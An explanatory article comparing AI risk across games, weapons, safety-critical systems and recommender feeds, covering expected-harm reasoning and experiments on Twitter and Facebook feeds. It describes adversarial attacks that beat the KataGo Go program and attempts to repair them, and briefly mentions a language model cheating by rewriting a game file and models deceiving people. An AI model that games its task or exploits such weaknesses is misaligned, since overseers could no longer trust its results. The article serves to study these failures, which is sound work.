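# Narrow and general AI, and why risk differs between games, recommendation, autonomous weapons and safety-critical systems

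## What makes one use of AI riskier than another?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that usually require human judgement, such as recognising what a picture shows, choosing a move in a game or answering a question in ordinary language. Most AI today learns from examples, called training data. Engineers feed a program a large collection of them and adjust the program until its answers are mostly right. People now use AI to play chess, filter spam, steer cars, assist surgeons and find targets for weapons. All of these systems make mistakes, and how much harm a mistake does depends heavily on what the system is used for. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) compares an image classifier that helps to diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, with one that identifies Lego bricks. Both may use the same technology, but misidentifying a brick wastes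 a few seconds, while a wrong answer about a mole can delay treatment for cancer.

People often sort AI systems by the range of tasks they can do, rather than by how they are used. A *narrow system* can do one task or a few related tasks. A chess engine, for example, can only find strong chess moves. A *general-purpose system* can do a wide range of tasks, or developers can adapt it to do them. An example is a chatbot that drafts letters, explains chemistry and writes computer code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, draws the same contrast.

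The line between narrow and general-purpose AI is blurry. That survey counts AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, but someone who sees molecular biology as a single domain might call it narrow. General-purpose AI is also not the same as artificial general intelligence, a disputed label for systems that match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The previous year's edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned against confusing the two and already counted several models of its time as general-purpose.

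*Deployment* means how people use a system, together with its surroundings, connections, permissions and supervision. A model is the trained core of a finished system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. If a company connected the same model to a recipe website and to a bank's payment system, the two deployments would carry very different risks.

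*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person choosing or approving each action. It depends on the deployment as well as the model. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define the autonomy of an agent (a system that takes actions such as clicking buttons or running code) as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability and environment. An agent that can call only a calculator, but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, has high autonomy and very little reach. A far more capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

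A *safety-critical system*, such as the control software of a surgical robot, is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. An *autonomous weapon*, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. An example is a missile that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects. Neither definition depends on how many different things the system can do.

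### Breadth and stakes

A chess engine and a drone that recognises targets are both narrow AI. The drone is more dangerous, but that does not mean its AI is more advanced, and its software may do nothing except tell tanks from lorries. The breadth of a system's abilities is a separate question from how much is at stake in its use. Four examples show the difference.

| | Little at stake | A great deal at stake |
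|---|---|---|
| Narrow system | Chess engine | Target-recognition drone |
| General-purpose system | General chatbot used for recipes | General agent with access to a power company's controls |

The systems in the top row are all narrow, but the harm they could cause ranges from a lost game to a person's death. The bottom row shows a similar range for general-purpose systems. A system that gives someone a bad recipe usually ruins a dinner, while one that sends a wrong command to a power company's equipment could cut off a town's electricity.

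Narrow AI systems can be dangerous, although documents that cover only general-purpose AI can give the impression that they are safe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting, excludes self-driving cars because they are narrow, which doesn't imply that they are safe. The *International AI Safety Report* also concentrated on general-purpose systems, but acknowledged that narrow AI can be highly relevant to risk and safety.

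The two questions are partly connected, though, because a system's breadth makes it harder to know in advance what the stakes will be. A chess engine stays in one cell of the table because nobody can use it for anything else. But a user who asked a chatbot for a soup recipe in the morning may ask it in the afternoon which wild mushrooms are safe to eat, or how much of a medicine to give a child. The chatbot has then moved into the right-hand column without anyone deciding that it should.

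The table also leaves out autonomy. One drone might mark vehicles on a screen for a human operator, while another attacks the vehicles it marks by itself. Only the second is an autonomous weapon, but both may use the same recognition software. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for AI agents, therefore uses separate ratings for what an agent is technically able to do and how much autonomy an organisation allows it. The organisation uses the ability rating to help decide how much autonomy to allow, but that rating alone does not determine the decision.

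Other work distinguishes less clearly between breadth, capability and supervision. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes a scale on which a system with restricted autonomy can conduct a single automated task and a system with partial autonomy can conduct a range of them. These levels differ in breadth at least as much as in supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions and tests, observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of how well an agent performs. A high score is evidence that an agent could do the work alone, but not evidence about whether a person will be checking it.

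### When an error becomes a safety problem

*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) defines safety as the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty, but only for unwanted outcomes severe enough to count as harmful. The definition comes from Möller and colleagues, who developed it for engineering in general.

Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as a harm only when its cost passes a certain threshold, and they don't treat outcomes below that threshold as a matter of safety. They define risk as the expected cost, which is the average cost of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A roulette player faces risk in this sense, since anyone can work out the odds. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the probabilities are unknown, or only partly known, for lack of information that someone could in principle collect. For example, an engineer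 who sends a robot into a kind of building where no robot has worked before doesn't have the probabilities needed to calculate the expected cost.

The distinction matters because the standard way of training a model deals only with risk, and with a version of risk that need not track human harm. Write X for the inputs, Y for the correct answers, h for the model, and L for a loss function, which scores how far the model's answer lies from the correct one. The ideal model is the one with the smallest expected loss:

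R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody knows the true distribution of X and Y, so engineers minimise the average loss over the m training examples they have:

R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

A system with a low average loss can still be unsafe for several reasons. The loss measures an abstract distance between answers, so unless someone rewrites it, training may penalize mistaking a child for a shadow no more than mistaking a shadow for a child. The training examples may also come from conditions unlike those in which the system will work, or include almost nothing from rare situations. In such situations, the model's answer depends almost entirely on assumptions built into its design rather than on data. Varshney and Alemzadeh give the example of a project to predict which IBM employees would resign. If the records include one employee in Australia who has gone 17 years without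 a promotion, and nobody similar, a prediction about that person is close to guesswork. The project sent such cases to a human for inspection. Finally, average results are reliably close to the expected loss only over many cases, so a system that makes a few grave decisions can do much worse in practice than its expected loss suggests, even if no better model exists.

They relax the demand for uses where errors do little harm. They group web advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering as "data products" and hold that mistakes there are not typically safety hazards, because such mistakes cause no immediate and severe harm to people. A company with such a product, they argue, can also train on billions of data points and test variants on live users, so little uncertainty remains about average performance, and minimising the average error is good enough. They considered the objection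 that an algorithm might show somebody an advertisement for a worse-paid job, and that this person might end up with a worse life, but left this harm out because they judged it delayed and only hypothetical.

This exclusion is the weakest part of the scheme. A company that runs a trial counting clicks learns about clicks, but not about what happens to a user over five years, when a delayed harm would show up. A small harm repeated a billion times may also add up to a large one, and a threshold that applies to single events will miss it. Whether recommendation systems do such harm is a separate, empirical question. The threshold is also partly a matter of custom, as Varshney and Alemzadeh concede when they point out that the public accepts many more deaths from cars than from commercial aircraft.

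Their broader observation that uses where errors are more serious also tend to be more uncertain looks sounder, though it generalises from a handful of examples. A surgical robot encounters combinations of tissues, instruments and surgeons that no training set covers, and nobody can test variants of it on a million patients.

### A working formula

Tan and colleagues adopt the definition of risk from the International Organization for Standardization, the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood. For a system that makes many separate decisions, one can break the likelihood into parts:

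**expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × chance that the error is not caught × severity**

Suppose two organisations use the same image detector. A photo service uses it to label customers' pictures, and a railway uses it to check that nothing is on the tracks at a level crossing, with a second safeguard as backup. Severity here means the average harm from one uncaught error. The figures in the table are invented.

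| Invented figures | Photo tagging | Level crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a day | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of error | 1% | 0.1% |
| Errors a day | 10,000 | 1 |
| Chance that an error is not caught | 100% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 10,000 | 0.1, or one every ten days |
| Severity of an uncaught error | Trivial: a wrong label | Possibly a death |

The photo service lets through 100,000 times as many errors as the railway. Drivers usually get off the tracks in time, so suppose one in a hundred uncaught errors at the crossing kills someone. Then someone dies at the crossing about every 1,000 days, or just under three years, even though the detector is right 99.9% of the time. The crossing is still the more harmful use as long as one death is worse than the ten million wrong labels the photo service lets through in that time.

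The formula also helps people decide what to fix. If the railway catches 99% of errors instead of 90%, it cuts the expected harm tenfold, the same reduction it would get by lowering the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%. A better safeguard may well be cheaper than a model ten times as accurate. The photo service has no comparable reason to pay anyone to check its labels.

### What the formula leaves out

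An expected value is an average, so it doesn't show whether errors happen together. With the invented figures above, a hundred crossings have ten uncaught errors a day on average. If the crossings fail independently, most days bring about ten. If they all run the same software and it fails in the same weather, nine days may pass without an error, and on the tenth all hundred crossings fail at once. This is a *correlated failure*, in which the same error occurs in many places together because they all run the same model or software. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, gives a similar example in which one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all choose unsafe actions because of a fault in their decision-making AI.

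Correlated errors can also make a check ineffective. If the railway's second safeguard is another camera feeding the same model, it will tend to miss the same cars. The 90% catch rate then falls towards zero, leaving the crossing with close to one uncaught error a day.

The sum also needs numbers that people often do not have. An error rate of 0.1% comes from tests in particular places and seasons. If the rate in heavy snow could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 5%, the expected harm on a snowy day is uncertain by a factor of fifty, and more careful multiplication does not help. For this situation Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a counterpart to the safety margin that engineers build into a bridge. Let θ stand for the unknown conditions, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best model one could have picked had θ been known. The engineer then looks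 for the model with the smallest worst-case shortfall:

max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

Such a model may be slightly less accurate in normal use, and it protects only against conditions somebody thought to include in θ. Their other strategies are to remove the hazard by design (for instance, by using models that people can understand and dropping inputs that have no causal connection with the outcome), make the system fail safely, and add procedures such as audits.

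It makes sense to treat errors as random only when nobody is trying to cause them. The inputs that Tan and colleagues warn about include adversarial ones, which an attacker designs to evade a system's perception or make it fail. An attacker who finds one that works can often reuse it, so a detector that errs on one in a thousand ordinary images may err on nearly every image an opponent has prepared. This risk is greater for a military drone than for software that sorts photos, because a tank crew has a strong motive to fool the drone and few people have a motive to fool the photo software.

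The formula counts only errors. A weapon that kills only the people its operators meant to kill has made none, so its expected harm comes out as zero however many it kills. The same goes for a chatbot that writes a convincing fraudulent letter at a criminal's request. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) instead covers misuse, in which people use a model's abilities for harm, and misalignment, in which the system applies its abilities harmfully without anyone deliberately misusing it. It sets aside the harm that models do by performing important tasks incompetently, which is the only kind the formula measures. Anyone judging a weapon or a powerful agent also has to consider the harm it can do when it works.

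### Two early lists of deployment features

Tan et al. and Shevlane et al. each listed features of a deployment that raise or lower its risk. Both lists are early frameworks, and they address different concerns. Tan et al. wanted to help organisations see whom a planned system might hurt, especially when the system does not look dangerous. Shevlane et al. were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and they listed features that a developer can adjust after testing a model.

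| Feature | Tan and colleagues | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Domain; consequences of the system's actions; effects on protected groups and on inequality | Whether the developer prohibits certain high-stakes uses |
| Scale | Size of the population affected | Users, agents running at once, calls per day, applications built on the model |
| Surroundings and reach | How open the environment is | Tools such as web browsing, code execution and control of robots |
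| Autonomy | A human executes, a human supervises, or neither | Answering queries or executing tasks; length of the chains of actions |
| Intervention | Manual override, and how quickly it works | Monitoring by the provider; automatic filtering of outputs |
| Breadth | Type of task, for systems that go on learning after deployment | One model for many applications, or a narrower version for each |
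| Position of the people affected | Whether they can opt out; whether they understand the system; who is accountable | No counterpart |

Several of these features affect a particular term of the formula. Scale raises the number of decisions. Openness raises the chance of error. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a cleaning robot in a park encounters weather and rough ground that a robot in a flat never will. Their example for severity is a program that scores essays slightly inaccurately. This matters little for ungraded homework, but in a national exam a student may lose a place at university because of a small error.

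One example cited in support of supervision is a property company whose software forecast house prices and bought houses. The forecasts went wrong during the COVID-19 pandemic, the software went on to buy more than 6,000 houses, and the company lost over $420 million. A competitor that kept people supervising its purchases did fairly well. The case shows that a narrow system can cause large financial losses without physically harming anyone. It is only suggestive evidence for supervision, because the two companies also differed in other ways.

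The last row of the table reflects the difference in viewpoint. A developer cannot control whether the applicant had another way to claim benefits, but this may be the feature that matters most to the applicant. Shevlane and colleagues include features that hardly arise with a classifier: whether users can fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purposes), and whether it has access to many users' conversations at once and could make plans across them.

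Neither list is weighted, so an assessor has no rule for balancing a very large user base against an excellent manual override, and Tan and colleagues explicitly leave the estimation of risks to later work. More recent guidance still begins with the deployment. Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The first of its four parts is to assess and bound the risks before an agent goes into use, according to *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

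Shevlane and colleagues doubt that assessing how an AI system is used can ever be enough. Regulation by application, such as the high-risk list in the then-draft EU AI Act, rates the domain in which a system works. They argue that a model with sufficiently dangerous abilities could do harm in a domain that looks harmless, and that if it is also poorly aligned, even a small, restricted deployment could pose an extreme risk. They therefore want the model assessed as well as the domain. Their argument applies only if the model has abilities such as breaking into computer networks or deceiving people, and if the deployment gives it some path to the outside world. A chess engine has no such abilities, so its risk depends almost entirely on how it is deployed. A general agent may have both the abilities and the path, in which case giving it a harmless task does not establish that its risk is low.

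## Why do the mistakes of game-playing programs do so little harm?

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, and reached a superhuman level in all three within a day. It misplayed millions of games while learning, without harming anyone. Games make it easy for a program to learn and also make its errors harmless, but a program used outside games can still learn easily when its errors are no longer harmless.

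### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) combined with a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for every move (p) and an estimate of how the game will end (v), where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1.

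The search uses the network to look ahead. Starting from the current position, AlphaZero tries out a line of moves in memory, favouring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions so far and have had few tries. During training it does this 800 times before each move. The moves it ends up trying most often are usually better than the network's first guess, so the share of tries that each move received gives an improved set of probabilities, π. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides from these until the game ends with a result, z. Training then adjusts the network's numbers, θ, to reduce

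l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network put v at 0.9 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.9)² = 3.61, while an estimate of −0.8 would have given 0.04. The second term shrinks as p gets closer to π. The third, weighted by a constant c, keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

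AlphaZero started from random moves and saw no human games. It played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. It overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours, and the fully trained version lost none of the games in their 100-game match.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, credits AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. "General" here describes the method, which DeepMind used to train a separate, narrow system for each of three games. The system trained to play chess cannot play Go.

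### Easy to learn, harmless to get wrong

The method depends on several properties of board games. The rules never change, so what the program learns in early games still holds in later ones. Software can simulate the game exactly. DeepMind gave AlphaZero perfect knowledge of the rules, and its search uses them to work out the position after each move, recognise the end of a game and score it. The score is indisputable because the rules define who has won. A new game takes little computing time, so the program can start again as often as needed.

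A game-playing program's mistakes do little harm because the program can affect little beyond the game. AlphaZero's only output is a move, and the software around the network sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before choosing, so the worst it can do is play a bad legal move. Even if that move loses the game, the pieces go back to their starting squares and the next game is unaffected. Nothing outside the board changes unless people have attached something to the result, such as prize money.

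The surrounding software restricts a program to legal moves, but a program can play well without that restriction. Some models learn chess by predicting the next move in written records of games, without access to the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes ways to attack models that generate sequences like this. In one, the attacker always plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Such an attack could not work on AlphaZero. AlphaZero also cannot cheat by rewriting the file that stores the game, as a language model with access to that file could.

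In the formula for expected harm, the properties that help a program learn reduce its chance of error, while those that confine its output reduce the severity of each error. A system can have either set of properties without the other. Suppose engineers build a very accurate simulator of a chemical plant, with a clear score and as many restarts as they want. A controller could learn there much as AlphaZero did, wrecking the simulated plant a million times without harming anyone. But its first serious error after the engineers connect it to the real plant could kill someone. Engineers have already moved controllers from simulated air combat to real aircraft, where a crash does real damage. A program that writes limericks is the opposite case. It has no exact rules or agreed score to learn from, but a bad limerick does no damage.

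### A superhuman program with a blind spot

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. They score by enclosing territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely. A weaker player can take a handicap, usually extra stones on the board at the start.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two games out of three. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) called this the first official series victory by a human over KataGo under the competition's conditions. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reported that Shin had chosen the handicap, worth about 18 points, because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Even after winning, he was not confident that he could beat KataGo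 consistently with two extra stones.

Yet a program that plays Go badly had beaten an earlier version of KataGo almost every time. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained this program purely to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. It played repeatedly against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats, and it trained only on its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero would have assumed an opponent like itself. It could run that network on any position but could not inspect the numbers inside. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

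The first attacker exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then blocked early passes with a hand-written rule, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in its next test.

They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's website, describes the method. The attacker forms a group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of its own stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and the attacker captures it and wins the game.

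This attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo that examined about 4,000 positions before each move, which is enough to play far better than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Amateur players could still beat the attacker, so it had not found a better way to play Go in general.

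In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. A safeguard that calls in a person only when a program is unsure would therefore have called no one for most of the game, though a reasonably good human player looking at the board could have seen the danger.

People could copy the attack because it is an idea about shapes, not a long sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team learned it by studying the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone handicap. A human professional with that handicap would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players used the method against several more Go programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

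KataGo had not found the weakness by itself, even after tens of millions of games, because a program that plays only copies of itself learns to deal with what those copies do. If none of them ever tries to capture a ring, it never has to defend one. An idealised form of self-play does, in theory, end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but training in practice can fall short of that.

### Attempts to repair it

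KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired program, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues studied this repair more thoroughly and tried two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program around a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the older type was causing the weakness. They trained new attackers against all three.

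| Repair | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Defender needlessly gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round, small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |
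| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained from an earlier starting point, long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman when it searches 64 positions a move. The repairs did help, and more search sometimes helped a great deal. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender searched 4,096 positions. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing, but a slightly altered attack got through again. The attacker with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender. A human who has learned to watch for rings doesn't have this trouble, because they can recognize a bigger ring as the same threat.

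Because the vision transformer also lost, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, though they do not rule out that a much larger transformer or another design would do better. They suggest training against a far wider collection of attacks, or letting the defender keep learning during an attack. The first approach takes a lot of computing for now, because in their nine-round experiment finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

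Researchers have since looked for similar weaknesses in other game-playing systems. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID, which searches for game situations that expose an agent's weaknesses. MADRID is faster than methods that have to train an attacker first, and it works with agents of any design.

In August 2026 KataGo's developers began moving its main training run to transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than the earlier networks. Their announcements do not mention rings, and greater strength is weak evidence that the problem is gone, because the beaten programs were already strong.

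### What changed when a chess program got an arm

In July 2022 a robot at the Moscow Chess Open broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. AP's *Chess-playing robot breaks child’s finger at Moscow event* (2022) describes a video in which the machine captures a piece and then clamps onto the boy's finger as he makes his reply. Four adults rushed in and struggled to free him. He came back the next day with the finger in a cast and finished the tournament, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy’s Finger* (2022).

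The video shows the order of events, but the technical cause is unclear. The public explanations come from chess officials. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told TASS that the boy had hurried when he should have given the robot time to answer. *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament* (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022) quotes a translation in which he added that the operators had apparently "overlooked some flaws". The fuller version in PC Gamer's *A chess-playing robot broke a kid's finger* has him saying that the federation, which had rented the machine, had nothing to do with it. International Business Times reported that Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian chess federation, said the child had apparently broken the safety rules by not waiting. Smagin could recall no earlier case.

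Both men had reason to play down the organisers' share of the blame. Neither explained why the gripper closed on a finger, or why it took several adults to get the finger out. The boy probably did move too soon, since both officials said so and the video supports their account, but that explains only why his hand was in the way. A rule that a seven-year-old must wait for a machine is a poor safeguard, because sooner or later a child will forget it. A limit on grip strength, or a sensor that stopped the arm whenever a hand was over the board, would have protected a child who forgot.

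Nothing in these accounts suggests that the robot chose a bad chess move. Had the same software played an impatient child on a screen, at worst it would have ignored a click that came too early. The arm allowed it to exert physical force as well, which the rules of chess do not restrict. Changing the strength of the chess engine would not have changed how dangerous the robot was.

### From winning games to working in the world

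Success at games need not carry over to harder and more important work. Scientific American's *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, an opinion piece from 2018, calls it the conflation error to assume that a program which beats every human at Go must be ready for such work. It argues that chess and Go are "well bounded" because a rulebook from a century ago is still correct. Insurance claims and supply chains have rules that nobody can write down completely, and new regulations and products keep changing them.

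That part of the argument holds up well, and AlphaZero's design supports it, since its search cannot run without exact rules. The piece's reassurances about AI in general are less convincing. If we can learn little from a win at Go about how a system will handle insurance claims, we can also learn little about whether that system will be safe. The distinction between bounded and unbounded problems is about how hard a task is to learn, and the boy in Moscow was hurt even though the game he was playing was bounded.

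KataGo played far above human level on average, but even within Go it made a blunder that an amateur could learn to provoke. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings in which to prevent such failures, because the program is so strong, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and the game is inherently adversarial. They expect prevention to be harder in open-ended uses. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in autonomous vehicles or automated trading could have dire consequences.

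These worries are reasonable, but the experiments tested Go programs, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be unusually vulnerable. Unlike many real attackers, the attackers in the experiments could play as many practice games as they liked against a copy that never changed, and then had a whole game to set up the trap. Many useful systems also have no opponent. Still, the results show that a system with superhuman average performance can make gross errors. People have to test other systems to find out how often they make such errors.

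AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, three quite different games, with nearly the same settings and no human examples. It beat champion programs at chess and shogi, and at Go it beat a version of DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo Zero that had trained for only three days. This is good evidence that self-play with search can find excellent strategies wherever someone can supply exact rules, a score and plentiful practice. It may well work on other problems that people can describe this completely. If a system will act outside its simulator, someone still has to check how closely the simulator matches the real surroundings and what harm the system's worst output could do there.

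## Are recommendation systems low-risk?

A recommender is a program that selects and ranks items for someone from a collection too large to look through by hand. Shops use recommenders to suggest products, and social-media companies use them to fill the feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the app. Mistakes mostly hardly matter when a shop is suggesting kettles. For social-media feeds, the evidence is mixed, and some of the accusations are very serious. Writers on AI nevertheless often use recommenders as the standard example of a system whose mistakes hardly matter. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, calls the impact of a faulty recommender "lenient" and that of a faulty autonomous vehicle "severe", and Varshney and Alemzadeh likewise left media recommendation out of their account of safety.

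### How a recommender works

Most recommenders predict what a person will do. The company records what its users click, watch and buy, and trains a model on those records. For each item it might show, the model estimates the probability of several actions. In April 2023 Twitter, which became X that July, predicted ten of them, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. A shop would predict clicks and purchases instead. The program then combines the predictions into a score and shows the items with the highest scores first:

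score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

People at the company choose the weights, w, which can matter as much as the predictions. In an invented example, a like counts for 1 point, and a reply or a long look counts for 10 points each.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a long look | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.25 |
| An insulting post about a politician | 4% | 3% | 3% | 0.64 |

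The insult ranks first, even though the user is less than half as likely to like it as to like the photo. A reply that calls the post disgraceful earns it as many points as one that praises it. If each of the three actions counted for 1 point, the photo would rank first, with 0.115 points to the insult's 0.10.

The program then records how the user responds, and the company uses the response to train the model further. The recommender therefore partly produces its own training data, because it learns most about the items it showed.

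### Why a bad product suggestion does little harm

If a shop keeps suggesting kettles to someone who has just bought one, the customer can see the suggestion is silly and ignore it. A customer who buys a bad kettle on the shop's advice can usually send it back. Some suggestions are more dangerous, such as diet pills for someone with an eating disorder, but there the danger comes mostly from the product.

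The shop can also find out quickly whether a new version of its recommender is better. It shows the new version to a random half of its customers and the old one to the rest, and compares sales. If each half has a million customers and about 2% of them buy something, the shop can measure the difference between the two percentages to within about 0.04 percentage points. Because customers were assigned at random, any larger difference almost certainly comes from the recommender.

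Social-media companies run the same kind of test, but a feed differs from a shop in several ways. A purchase costs money, so it is fairly good evidence that the customer wanted the product, and a return shows that the customer regretted it. Time spent on an infuriating post is weaker evidence, because the post is free and the user cannot return it. Users also cannot easily notice a bad choice, because they don't see the posts that the program ranked too low for them to reach. Posts can also harm people who never see them, for example by stirring up hatred of a minority. People write posts with an audience in mind, so a ranking that rewards insults may lead to more of them.

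A feed makes these choices on a huge scale. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that 231 million people in the United States used Facebook every month in the second half of 2020. If half of them opened it on a given day and saw 20 posts each, Facebook's software picked 2.3 billion posts that day for one country. At that scale, even a tiny average harm per post could add up, so it matters how large that harm is.

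### What people click on and what they want

Companies rank posts by engagement because they can observe it for every post, whereas they rarely ask users what they thought of a post. Engagement is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company or its users care about. Milli and colleagues tested how good a proxy it was on Twitter.

In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. For comparison, the researchers collected a *chronological* feed of the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. The participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

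The political tweets the algorithm chose were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile towards the other political side, both by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around their average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 puts the average tweet from the algorithm above about 59% of the chronological ones. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection, by 0.17 standard deviations.

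Overall, participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own randomised tests that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Judging the algorithm by time spent would therefore have meant approving political tweets that users said they did not want.

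Asking users what they want is only a partial remedy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less hostile. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Breaking ties between equally popular tweets in favour of the less hostile one worked better. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general. They also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes.

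### Experiments with real feeds

Researchers have tested whether feeds change people's attitudes for longer by altering some users' feeds and leaving others alone. The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in a collaboration between academics and Meta, which owns both. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

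*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political knowledge did not change significantly, and neither did their *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

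Nyhan and colleagues tested whether Facebook polarises people by showing them posts from those who agree with them. For three months, they moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in some participants' feeds. These posts made up 36.2% of what those participants saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. Among 23,377 users, the change had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

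Another experiment in the project removed reshared posts. This did not reduce polarisation either, and it lowered political knowledge, according to *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

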